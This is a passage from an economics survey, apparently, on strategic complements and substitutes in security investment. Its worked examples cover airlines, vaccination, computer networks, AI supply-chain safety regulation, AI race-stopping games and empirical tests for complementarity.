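| Weakest link: min(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best shot: max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both must succeed: p₁p₂ | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| One success is enough: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

The first and third rows show complements, and the second and fourth show substitutes. The signs don't depend on the numbers chosen. The cross-difference is the rise in p₁ times the rise in p₂ when both firms must succeed, as in the liability chain, and minus that product when one success is enough.

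*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) describes an organization whose staff share a disk drive. An intruder can reach the drive through any desktop computer, so one careless user can undo everyone else's precautions. With research, by contrast, one firm's investment can make another's less valuable. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) models two firms looking for the same discovery, which both can use if either finds it. If each succeeds half the time and the discovery is worth 100 to each, a firm's research is worth 50 to it when the other firm does none, but only 25 when the other does some too.

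If only total effort matters, the system works with probability f(x₁ + x₂), and the cross-derivative is f″. Suppose the system never works without effort and works 80% of the time with two units. If one unit makes it work 60% of the time, the second unit adds less than the first, and the cross-difference is 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4. If one unit makes it work only 20% of the time, the cross-difference is 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Because the sign of f″ can change with total effort, the same two firms' efforts can be complements when total effort is low and substitutes when it is high.

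Some systems need several firms to succeed, but not all. If a system works when at least two of three firms succeed, the cross-derivative of its success probability in p₁ and p₂ is 1 − 2p₃. The first two firms' efforts are therefore complements when the third usually fails, because both are then needed, and substitutes when it usually succeeds, because one of them is then enough.

### Free riding when agents move in turn

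*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares systems whose reliability depends on total effort, the weakest link or the best shot. Each agent values a working system and pays for its own effort, and each increase in combined effort raises reliability by less than the last.

For example, suppose a combined effort of F makes the system work with probability √F, and each unit of effort costs 1. A working system is worth 1.2 to firm A and 1 to firm B. If each firm acted alone, A would choose an effort of 0.36 and B would choose 0.25.

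When security depends on total effort and the firms choose at the same time, each firm tops up the other's effort to the amount it would choose alone. Since A would top up anything below 0.36, B does nothing and A provides the full 0.36. The system then works 60% of the time.

If B moves first, the outcome is the same. If A moves first, it also does nothing, because B will then provide effort of 0.25. The system works only 50% of the time, but A gets 0.6, compared with 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 from providing the effort itself. When moving first, A would provide the effort only if the system were worth more than twice as much to it as to B.

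Varian proves that under total effort, the system is never more reliable when agents move in turn than when they move at the same time, and it can be less reliable. Reliability does not drop if the agent with the lower ratio of benefit to cost moves first. Each agent prefers to move first, because it can then leave the work to the other. The first mover is the "lean and hungry" leader of the earlier table, who spends less to make the follower spend more.

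With a weakest link, moving in turn removes the worse equilibria, as in the railroad game. Any common effort from 0 to 0.25 is an equilibrium when the firms choose simultaneously, but both choose 0.25 when they move in turn, whichever moves first.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, but best shot has a second equilibrium when the firms value the system about equally. If B provides 0.25, A cannot add to it and would have to pay for the full 0.36 to raise reliability from 50% to 60%, a gain worth only 0.12 to A. So when the firms choose at the same time, either A or B doing all the work is an equilibrium. If they move in turn, the first mover does nothing.

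If all agents are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is efficient however many there are. Under total effort, adding agents leaves the equilibrium effort unchanged but raises the efficient amount, because more agents benefit. Varian finds that when agents' costs differ, adding agents tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, because the lowest-cost agent supplies the effort, but a weakest-link system less reliable, because the highest-cost agent determines the level of effort.

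### Two airlines

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had checked the bomb onto a flight in Malta, and it passed through Frankfurt and London without another inspection. Pan Am's screening of newly checked bags could not have stopped it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) used airlines to study protection against risks that depend on other agents' choices.

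Suppose that an unprotected airline has a 0.2 probability of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 0.1 probability of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. Losing a plane costs 1,000. Protection costs c and stops all bombs in an airline's own bags, but not bombs in bags from the other airline. An airline's expected costs are:

| | Other airline unprotected | Other airline protected |
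|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 | 200 |
| Protected | c + 100 | c |
| Value of protection before its cost | 180 | 200 |

The 0.8 appears because a bomb from the other airline can't further harm a plane that has already been destroyed. Protection is worth 20 more when the other airline is protected, so the investments are complements. This is the product technology again, because a plane survives only if neither airline's bags destroy it.

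If protection costs 185 and the airlines choose at the same time, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does. If the other airline invests, an airline's expected cost is 185 with investment and 200 without. If the other doesn't invest, its expected cost is 285 with investment and 280 without. Each airline's expected cost is therefore 95 lower in the equilibrium where both invest.

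Now suppose one airline moves first and the other sees its choice. If the leader invests, the follower's cost is 185 with investment and 200 without, so the follower invests and the leader's cost is 185. If the leader does not invest, the follower's cost is 285 with investment and 280 without, so the follower does not invest and the leader's cost is 280. The leader therefore invests, and so does the follower.

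The complementarity exists only because a plane cannot be destroyed twice. If a second bomb did as much extra damage as the first, protection would be worth 200 whatever the other airline did. The effect is tiny for rare events. With direct risk p, contagion risk q and loss L, the cross-difference is pqL. If both risks are one in a million and the loss is $1 billion, protection is worth $1,000 per flight, and the other airline's choice changes that by a tenth of a cent.

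The effect can be much larger when there are many agents and damage spreads widely. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a computer virus can infect a whole network. Suppose each unprotected computer has a 0.1 probability of infecting all the others, with the other numbers unchanged. With ten other unprotected computers, protection is worth 200 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 70. With 50, it is worth about 1. If each unprotected airline instead has a total contagion risk of 0.1, spread evenly over all the other airlines, protection is always worth at least 180, however many airlines are unprotected.

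### Tipping and cascades

When there are two equilibria, a few agents may be able to move everyone from one to the other. This is known as tipping, an idea Thomas Schelling made famous in the 1970s with a model of neighborhoods that suddenly change their racial composition. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives an example with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 each face a direct risk of 0.1 and pass a risk of 0.1 to each of the other airlines. Airline 3 faces a direct risk of 0.2 and passes a risk of 0.3 to each of the others. A loss costs 1,000. Protection costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

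| Other airlines that are protected | Value of protection to airline 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 |
| Only airline 2 | 100 × 0.7 = 70 |
| Only airline 3 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| Both | 100 |

Airline 2 is in the same position. Both airlines are willing to pay 85 only if airline 3 is protected. Protection is worth 162 to airline 3 if the others are unprotected, so there is an equilibrium in which no airline invests. But if a regulator makes airline 3 invest, the other two follow. Expected costs then fall from 433 to 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3.

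Airline 3 gains too, so it would not need a regulator if it could invest first where the others could see it.

In a cascade, agents follow one at a time. Suppose airline 2's protection costs 95 instead of 85. When airline 3 invests, protection becomes worth 90 to each of the others, so only airline 1 follows. Once airline 1 has invested, protection is worth 100 to airline 2, so it invests as well.

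Heal and Kunreuther also look for the smallest group that can tip the rest into investing. If an agent's investment raises every other agent's gain from investing by the same amount, regardless of who else has invested, they rank agents by that amount and pick from the top. In the airline example, airline 3 comes first because it passes on the largest risk.

The smallest group of firms that tips the others is not always the cheapest to persuade, although *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) states that it is. Suppose that when a large firm invests, every other firm's gain from investing rises by 2, and when any of three small firms invests, it rises by 1. If nobody else invests, the large firm would lose 2.9 by investing and each small firm would lose 0.5. The smallest group is the large firm alone, which a regulator could persuade for 2.9. But the regulator could persuade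 all three small firms for 1.5, and the large firm would then follow because its gain would rise by 3. If the regulator can wait for a cascade, it needs to persuade only one small firm, for 0.5. The proof in the 2004 paper shows only that the cheapest group has no unnecessary members, which does not rule out a smaller group.

### Whether increasing differences are enough for tipping

The 2006 paper claims that increasing differences are sufficient for tipping. Its proof also assumes that nobody investing and everybody investing are both equilibria, and the result fails without this assumption. In the two-airline example, the cross-difference is 20 whatever protection costs. But if protection costs 210, neither airline wants to invest whatever the other does, and if it costs 150, both do. Each case has only one equilibrium, so tipping can't occur.

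Even when everyone investing and no one investing are both equilibria, the only group that can tip the rest may be everyone except one agent. Once all the others invest, the last agent will too, because everyone investing is an equilibrium. Suppose protection costs 185 in the computer example. One unprotected computer elsewhere on the network reduces the value of protection from 200 to 180, so no owner will invest until all the others have. In a network of 1,000 computers, a regulator would therefore have to persuade 999 owners, even though the network has increasing differences and both equilibria.

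*Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2010) adds conditions that rule this out. Each additional investor must raise everyone else's gain from investing by at least some fixed amount ε, and there must be enough agents. If the hardest agent to persuade would lose D by investing alone, any group with more than D/ε members can tip the rest.

In one of their examples, each of ten agents gets 0.5 if it stays idle, and otherwise gets the number of other agents that invest. ε is 1 and D is 0.5, so one agent can tip the others. If idle agents get 4 instead, five are needed to tip the rest, and if they get 8.5, nine are needed. Adding more agents would help only if D did not grow with them.

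The airlines that spread their risk evenly do not meet these conditions either, because each has less effect as the number of airlines grows. If protection costs 185, a tipping group must contain about 22% of the airlines, however many there are. That is still a much smaller share than in the computer network.

In another example in the 2010 paper, agent i gets 0.91i if it stays idle. If it invests, it gets a payoff equal to the number of other agents that invest. If agent 10 invests, agent 1 follows because 1 is more than 0.91, then agent 2 because 2 is more than 1.82, and so on up to agent 9. Full investment is not an equilibrium, though Heal and Kunreuther call it one, because agent 10 gets 9 from investing and would get 9.1 from staying idle. If a subsidy made it invest, it would stop when the subsidy ended. Agent 9 would then get 8 from investing and 8.19 from staying idle, so it would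 stop too, and so on until nobody invested.

### Vaccination and partial protection

Vaccination differs from airline security because it also protects against infection from other people. Suppose that an unvaccinated person catches a disease from the environment with probability 0.2 and from another unvaccinated person with probability 0.1, and that illness costs 1,000. As with the airlines, an unvaccinated person's expected cost is 280 if the other person is unvaccinated and 200 if the other is vaccinated. Vaccination removes this whole cost, so it is worth less when the other person is vaccinated, which makes the two people's vaccinations substitutes.

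If vaccination costs 240, exactly one of the two gets vaccinated, and it could be either. If they decide in turn, the first declines and the second gets vaccinated, so the first has an expected cost of 200 and the second has a cost of 240.

A single formula covers both cases. Let protection block a share b of the risk from others, so b is 0 for the airlines and 1 for the vaccine. If the other agent is protected, protection is worth pL. If not, it is worth pL + (1 − p)qL − (1 − b)qL. The cross-difference is therefore

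(p − b)qL.

The airlines' investments are complements only if b, the share of bombs in transferred bags that the new equipment catches, is less than p, the direct risk. If the direct risk is 0.2 and the equipment catches 30% of those bombs, an airline has less reason to invest when the other one does. If the direct risk is one in a million, the investments are substitutes when the equipment catches more than one in a million of those bombs.

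### Security on large networks

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, applies Topkis's method to computer security. He begins with an agent whose system has a probability v of being breached if it spends nothing, and shows that a more vulnerable agent does not always spend more. In an example he takes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, spending x reduces the probability to v^(αx+1), where α measures how productive spending is. Suppose that α is 1, a breach costs 10, and earlier agents' spending lowers v:

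| Vulnerability v | Best spending |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 0 |

Some earlier spending makes it worthwhile for the agent to protect its system, but beyond a certain point, more earlier spending makes protection less necessary. The same two investments can therefore be complements at one level of risk and substitutes at another.

Lelarge then uses increasing differences to prove that an agent's best spending rises with the security of the network if extra spending never raises the agent's risk and reduces that risk by strictly more when the network is safer.

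To see when the condition holds, he studies a large random network in which each agent either buys protection or does not. Unprotected agents can suffer a direct attack, and anyone who does may infect neighbors, who may infect others. Strong protection makes infection impossible, while weak protection only makes it less likely. In his numerical examples, agents have ten neighbors on average, and an unprotected agent has a 1% risk of a direct attack and a 50% risk of infection from each infected neighbor. Weak protection reduces the second figure to 10%. Solving his equations gives the following reductions in an agent's probability of loss, in percentage points:

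| Share of agents protected | Reduction from weak protection | Reduction from strong protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 99 |
| 50% | 45 | 89 |
| 85% | 54 | 4 |
| 95% | 48 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Strong protection, like a vaccine, becomes less valuable as others buy it. Weak protection helps little while most of an agent's neighbors are infected, because one of them will probably infect the agent anyway. It becomes more valuable as the network gets safer, until the network is so safe that few agents need it.

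Protection can need a critical mass of buyers before it spreads. Suppose all agents have the same potential loss and weak protection costs 40% of it. If nobody else is protected, buying protection reduces an agent's risk by only 36 percentage points, so nobody buying is an equilibrium. Once about a quarter of agents are protected, buying becomes worthwhile, and the protected share grows to about 97%. An agent's expected cost then falls from 99% of the potential loss to about 55%.

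Strong protection does not create this coordination problem, but too few agents buy it. Lelarge proves that a planner would protect a larger share of agents than any equilibrium does, whether investments are complements or substitutes, because each agent ignores the benefit to others.

### Attackers who choose their targets

In Lelarge's model, attackers strike at random. If attackers can see who is protected, they may turn to someone who isn't, as burglars do when a house has a visible alarm. Heal and Kunreuther added this effect to their airline model in 2003 and 2004 by assuming that an unprotected airline faces a higher risk when more of the others are protected.

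In the two-airline example, suppose attackers shift toward the unprotected airline when only one is unprotected, raising its direct risk from 0.2 to 0.3 and the risk it passes on from 0.1 to 0.15. Protection is then worth 300 to an airline if the other is protected and 280 − 150 = 130 if the other is unprotected, so the cross-difference rises from 20 to 170. When attacks are rare, this shift in targets can matter far more than the fact that a plane can be destroyed only once.

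The effect is less clear with more airlines. When one airline invests, attackers may turn to those still unprotected, which then pass more risk to the others. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge this and assume that the total risk from other airlines still falls as more of them invest. Under that assumption, the shift in attackers' targets strengthens the complementarity and makes tipping easier.

An attacker's ability to shift targets can also turn substitutes into complements. Suppose that a burglar attacks one of two houses with probability 0.2, a successful burglary costs 1,000, and an alarm gives complete protection. The burglar picks an unprotected house if there is one, and chooses at random if neither has an alarm. An alarm is worth 100 if the neighbor has none, and 200 if the neighbor has one. If an alarm costs 150, there are two equilibria, as with the airlines: both neighbors buy alarms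 or neither does. But here each neighbor's alarm harms the other, and both are better off without alarms, since their expected cost is then 100 each instead of 150. If one neighbor moves first, it does not buy an alarm, because the other will then go without one too and the first neighbor's expected cost will be 100 instead of 150.

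## Safety spending by AI providers and the firms that build on their models

A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model invests before the firms that build products on that model. As *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes, the provider supplies the model and computing power, and the firms fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. For example, two firms have fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data.

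AI providers and the firms that build on their models can both spend on safety. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), firms depend on the provider's assurances about how its model behaves, while the provider can't foresee every risk that arises once the model is part of a product. But a firm can depend on the provider's safety work and still do less of its own when the provider does more. In two recent formal models, firms mostly respond to a safer base model by spending the same amount or less on safety.

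### Topping up to a target

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about canceled bookings. The provider first chooses its safety investment n and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Next, each firm chooses its own safety investment k. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

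Tsoy measures investment by the amount of data each party collects for safety training. The provider's n starts at 1, which stands for the model's safety before any extra training. Only the firms pay for accidents, and a firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of imperfect safety, and β measures how quickly more data reduces the extra cost. The effective total amount of data is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with a firm's particular task than the firm's own data does.

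Let A be the profit a firm loses per unit rise in its costs, and λ the price of a unit of its safety investment. If the model changes firms' costs only slightly, A is roughly constant, and the firm maximizes

−Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β − λk.

Its marginal payoff, βAb/(k + n^ρ)^(β+1) − λ, depends on the two investments only through the effective total. It is zero when that total equals

T = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

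so the firm invests T − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target T. The cross-derivative of the firm's payoff is negative, so the provider's investment is a substitute for the firm's, as when security depends on total effort with diminishing returns.

Suppose that ρ = ½, β = 1, λ = 1 and Ab = 10,000, which makes the target 100:

| Provider invests | Effective contribution | Each firm invests | Effective total |
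|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

When the provider raises its investment from 1 to 400, each firm spends 19 less and the firm's product is no safer. If the target stays the same, total safety rises only once the provider invests more than 10,000, because the firms then have no safety spending left to cut. Total safety can also rise if the target does, for example because accidents become more expensive or safety data becomes cheaper.

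Tsoy shows that firms top up the provider's safety spending in the same way under any smooth formula in which accident costs fall at a diminishing rate as the effective total rises. The result requires the two contributions to add together, so that a firm can replace whatever the provider leaves out.

### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider pays nothing for accidents in this model, so it gains from safety only through its fees. Bargaining gives it a share φ of what each firm gains by using the model. If there are m firms that pay by subscription, and a unit of investment costs the provider λₚ, the provider invests until

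mφρλn^(ρ−1) = λₚ,

as long as the firms are still topping up. With 80 firms, φ = ½ and λₚ = 1, it invests 400.

Given how the firms respond, the provider and the firms would have the highest joint profit if the provider invested 1,600. That would cost the provider 1,200 more, but each firm could cut its own investment from 80 to 60, saving the firms 1,600 in total. As a group, the firms would be willing to pay for the extra investment. But each firm bargains separately after the provider has invested, and the provider receives only half of what it saves them. In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes 400 but doesn't make any product less safe, because the firms make up the difference.

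The provider has more reason to invest when it serves more firms, because they all benefit from the same work. If the target stays at 100, a provider with more than 400 firms does all the safety work itself. With 800 firms, the effective total is about 126.

The provider invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token, the unit of text that a model processes, because a per-token charge raises a firm's cost of production and reduces its profit by more than the provider collects. Competition between the firms makes them aim for more safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

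### Minimum-safety rules when firms top up

Suppose a regulator requires every product to reach a minimum effective total. A minimum below 100 changes nothing, because firms already reach 100 whatever the provider does. If the minimum is 150 and there are 80 firms, the provider still invests 400 and each firm raises its investment from 80 to 130. Each firm's combined accident and safety costs rise from 180 to about 197, and the provider bears half of the increase by charging a lower fee. With 800 firms, the provider reaches 150 by itself and the firms still invest nothing.

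A minimum investment rule for the provider mainly shifts safety work from the firms to the provider. If the provider with 80 firms has to invest at least 1,600, it spends 1,200 more and collects only 800 more in fees. Each firm gains 10, and the effective total stays at 100. To make the products safer, the rule would have to require more than 10,000. Tsoy warns that a rule this strict could drive the provider out of the market, and that a strict rule for firms could make them stop using the model.

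Moving some of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider also leaves investment unchanged if the provider and each firm settle the fee and the firm's safety work in a single negotiation. The provider just charges more. In the liability chain, by contrast, the agents did not negotiate over their precautions, so the division of liability determined how much each one spent.

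### A weak rule that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion about weak rules. In the simplest version of their model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, and the provider and one firm agree how to share revenue. The provider then brings the model to safety level g, and the firm raises it to a final level s. If the provider's share of revenue is δ, the payoffs are

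provider: δrs − c₀g²
firm: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²,

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ measure the cost of providing it. If either party drops out, both get zero.

Without a rule, the firm adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) to whatever level the provider has reached. With equal shares and r = c₀ = c₁ = 1, the provider reaches 0.25 and the firm adds another 0.25. The outcomes under various minimums for the firm's final product are:

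| Minimum final safety | Provider's level | Firm adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 makes the final product less safe, even though the firm already reaches 0.5. The minimum lets the provider stop investing in safety, because the firm must then make up the difference or leave the market. The provider saves all its spending on safety and loses only a little revenue, while the firm nearly doubles its own contribution.

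Laufer and colleagues show that a minimum lowers safety exactly when it is below the final level the parties would reach without it and the provider gains by doing only enough to keep the firm in the market while the firm just complies. In the example, a provider that does nothing gets half of the minimum, which exceeds the 0.1875 it would get without a minimum if the minimum is above 0.375. Every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore lowers safety. If the provider's share of revenue is only 20%, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5.

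In every version of this safety-only game where both parties receive part of the revenue, some weak rule backfires. This remains true even if the parties choose their shares after the regulator announces the rule. With a minimum safety level of 0.49, they maximize their joint payoff by giving the provider about 88% of the revenue. The provider then does about half of the safety work, but final safety is still 0.49.

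In the full model, both parties also choose how much to invest in performance. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule still backfires if both parties would invest in performance and safety without the rule. The theorem as printed sets the minimum just below the provider's own level (0.25 in the example), which would be too low to have any effect. The argument requires a minimum just below the final level.

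Rules for both parties can work better. If the provider must raise safety to 0.5 and the firm must raise it to 1, each adds 0.5 and gets a payoff of 0.25. Both are better off than without rules, and the product is twice as safe. Each party benefits from the other's safety work, but without rules neither could rely on the other to do more than was individually profitable.

### Why the two models disagree

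Tsoy says the difference arises because Laufer and colleagues assume a quadratic cost of safety and do not directly model competition between firms or the bargaining process. Either the assumption about costs or the one about bargaining is enough to explain the difference.

In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before but costs the firm the same, so the firm aims for a fixed total level of safety. If the provider does less, the firm makes up the difference without being required to, so a legal minimum below that total has no effect. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, each unit of safety brings in the same revenue but costs the firm more than the one before, so the firm aims to add a fixed amount. If the provider does less, the final product is less safe, and the firm adds more only when the product would otherwise fall below the legal minimum.

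The second difference is who pays for compliance. Laufer and colleagues give the provider a share of revenue and leave the firm to pay for everything it adds. The rule therefore has an inducement effect: the provider can do less and make the firm do more at the firm's own expense. Tsoy's provider receives a share of what remains after the firm has paid for accidents and safety work, so it bears part of any compliance cost. If the provider in Laufer and colleagues' model were paid this way, a weak rule could not raise its payoff at any level of g. At the level the provider would choose without the rule, the firm would already comply, so the rule would not lower the provider's payoff there either. The provider would therefore have no reason to change its investment.

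The disagreement can be explained without competition. In Tsoy's approximation, competition changes each firm's target, but the firm still tops up to that target however much its rivals invest.

In the model of Laufer and colleagues, as in the arms race, whether the firm's action complements the provider's depends on how one measures the firm's action. Without a required minimum, the amount the firm adds doesn't depend on the provider's level, but the final level rises with it. With a binding minimum, the firm adds less when the provider does more, except that its addition jumps up from zero when the provider does just enough to keep it in the market. When the minimum is 1, for example, the firm drops out if the provider's level is below 0.29 and adds 0.71 if the level is exactly 0.29.

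### Safeguards that need a sound base model

The provider's spending would encourage the firm's if a better base model made the firm's own safeguards more useful. Neither paper models this, but a simple illustration shows the sign. Suppose a firm spends k on writing instructions that tell the model which requests to refuse. The model is sound with probability q(n), which rises with the provider's investment. A sound model follows the instructions, which then prevent a share d(k) of a loss L. An unsound model ignores them. The firm's payoff is

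−L[1 − q(n)d(k)] − k,

and its cross-derivative is Lq′(n)d′(k), which is positive if more spending improves both the model and the instructions. The two investments are complements.

If the loss is 100, and the firm's instructions cost 20 and prevent 40% of the loss when the model is sound, then their expected benefit is 16 if the model has a 0.4 probability of being sound and 36 if the probability is 0.9. The firm would write them only in the second case, so a rule that made the provider raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.9 would also lead the firm to write the instructions. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a rule for the provider makes firms do less.

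A separate filter that is needed only when the base model fails is a substitute for the provider's safety spending, like the assembler's inspections of incoming parts. Many safeguards partly complement that spending and partly substitute for it. In those cases, the two investments are complements overall if extra spending by the firm prevents more loss when the model is sound than when it is unsound.

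Fine-tuning could create complementarity too. Laufer and colleagues note that training a model for better performance can undo some of its safety training, although in their model the firm can only raise safety. Suppose instead that fine-tuning destroys half of the provider's safety work unless the firm pays to preserve it. If revenue is proportional to final safety, that half is worth more when the provider has invested more, so the firm has more reason to pay.

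### When one rival stops

Competing AI developers face a different problem, because a firm may want to stop development only if its rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could wipe out both firms' profits. Once both stop, the risk disappears, and each keeps earning money from what it has built.

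A firm that stops advancing its technology while its rival continues falls behind and remains exposed to the risk. If the rival has already stopped, stopping removes all the risk. Past a certain level of technology, the risk outweighs what a firm could gain by pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped, so when one firm visibly stops, the other stops at once. Either firm can therefore end the race, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never go past that level in equilibrium if each sees immediately when the other stops.

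If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime and still faces the risk. In one numerical example, racing forever is worth 1.18 times a firm's current profit per period, and an immediate stop by both firms is worth 10 times that profit. Stopping first is worth 0.96 times that profit if the rival takes 30 periods on average to notice, but 1.94 times if it takes five. Racing forever is an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than 15 periods, but when it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

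Faster detection can also make cooperation harder, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Suppose each firm in the example thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of being rational and would never stop if irrational. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and neither ever stops in any equilibrium. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a rational rival would respond soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

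## Testing for complementarity in data and experiments

A researcher who studies many pairs of suppliers and assemblers may find that assemblers spend more on protection when their suppliers do. Strategic complementarity would explain this, but both firms may face the same threat, or a regulator may have required both to spend. The assembler may also have learned from the supplier's spending that the danger was greater than it thought. In these cases, the two firms' spending can rise together even if the supplier's spending doesn't raise the assembler's gain from its own spending.

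### How a shared threat produces a false positive

The simplest test is a regression,

x₂ = α + βx₁ + γt + e,

where x₁ is the supplier's spending, x₂ is the assembler's, t is the size of the threat, and e stands for everything else that affects the assembler. The coefficient β is the assembler's response to one more unit of supplier spending. A regression estimates it correctly if the response is linear and e is unrelated to x₁ once t is held fixed. If the researcher can't measure the threat and leaves it out, the estimate in a large sample is instead

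β + γ × Cov(x₁, t)/Var(x₁).

Suppose each supplier spends an amount equal to the threat, plus 2 more if it receives a subsidy. Each assembler spends 2t − ½x₁, so it cuts its spending by half a unit for each extra unit the supplier spends. The investments are substitutes. There are four kinds of pairs, all equally common:

| Threat | Supplier subsidized | Supplier spends | Assembler spends |
|---|---|---|---|
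| 4 | No | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | No | 12 | 18 |
| 12 | Yes | 14 | 17 |

A regression that omits the threat gives a slope of about 1.38, although the true response is −0.5. Following the same pairs over several years would control for differences between them that never change, but the threat may change from year to year.

### Why moving first does not settle the direction of influence

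A leader can spend more because it expects the follower to spend more. In the earlier two-mover example, the leader spends 0.6 and the follower spends 0.5. If a government pays the follower 0.2 for each unit it spends, and the leader knows this in advance, the leader raises its spending to 0.7 and the follower raises its own to 0.65. A researcher who didn't know about the subsidy would see the follower spend 0.15 more after the leader spent 0.1 more, and would estimate that the follower spends 1.5 more for each extra unit the leader spends, when the true response is 0.5.

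This bias does not arise in the liability chain, because the supplier has no stake in what the assembler does. In general, the order of moves rules out reverse influence only if earlier agents do not anticipate later spending or do not care about it.

### Changing only the earlier agent's cost

The cleanest test is to change the supplier's cost and nothing else. In the table above, subsidized suppliers spend 10 on average and their assemblers spend 11, while unsubsidized suppliers spend 8 and their assemblers spend 12. Dividing the difference in assembler spending by the difference in supplier spending gives −1/2, the true response, even though the researcher never measured the threat.

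Economists call the subsidy an instrumental variable. It must change the supplier's spending and be unrelated to the threat, and assigning it by lottery among suppliers would ensure the second condition. It must also affect the assembler only through the supplier's spending. This condition fails if the supplier uses part of the subsidy to lower its prices, because the assembler then has more money for its own precautions.

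The assembler's response also depends on what it knows. If it sees the higher spending but not the subsidy, it may take the spending as a warning and respond to that. Announcing the subsidy avoids this problem. If the assembler can't observe the supplier's spending, it will respond only if it knows about the subsidy and can predict its effect.

Even a perfect experiment measures the response only over the range it covers. An assembler that is already at its spending limit will not react, whatever its payoff. In Lelarge's example, where an agent's best spending rises and then falls as its system becomes less vulnerable, fitting a straight line would average the rise and the fall and might show no effect.

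With three agents, a change in the first agent's cost changes how much both of the others spend. In the earlier three-mover case, when the first agent's spending rises from 0 to 1, the middle agent's falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the last agent's rises from 0.8 to 1.2. If the middle agent had stayed at 0.8, the last agent would have spent 1.4. To measure the last agent's response to the first alone, the researcher needs a separate change in the middle agent's cost.

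### Choosing the order before seeing the data

Vives and Vravosinos warn about choosing the order on actions after finding the equilibria, and their warning applies to tests as well as models. Echenique proved, with some qualifications, that every game with more than one equilibrium has strategic complements under some order.

Suppose an assembler spends 2, 0 and 1 when its supplier spends 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The assembler's spending does not rise steadily with the supplier's. But if the researcher ranks 2 as the assembler's lowest action, 0 as its middle one and 1 as its highest, the response rises at every step. In a two-agent chain with one-way dependence, a researcher who can reorder both agents' actions can always make the data fit complementarity, by ranking the supplier's actions according to what the assembler does after each. The researcher therefore has to fix the order before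 testing, because otherwise no data could count against complementarity.

### Inferring the sign from correlated choices

Several tests replace a randomized subsidy with assumptions about what the researcher cannot observe. Most were designed for agents who choose at the same time.

The test by de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, uses yes-or-no choices in many separate games. An agent's payoff from acting is

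u + δ × (number of others who act) − ε,

where only the agent itself knows ε. Actions are complements if δ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The main assumption is that the agents' private information is independent once the researcher has taken account of the observed conditions.

Under this assumption, agents' choices are uncorrelated if every game has the same equilibrium, because each agent reacts only to its private information and the probability that others will act. Correlation appears when different groups play different equilibria. Suppose that in half of all pairs each agent invests with probability 0.8, and in the other half each invests with probability 0.2. Each agent then invests half the time overall, but both invest in 34% of pairs instead of the 25% that independent choices would produce. If the actions are substitutes, there may instead be two equilibria in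 which one agent invests with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. Both then invest in only 16% of pairs. De Paula and Tang proved that any such correlation has the same sign as δ.

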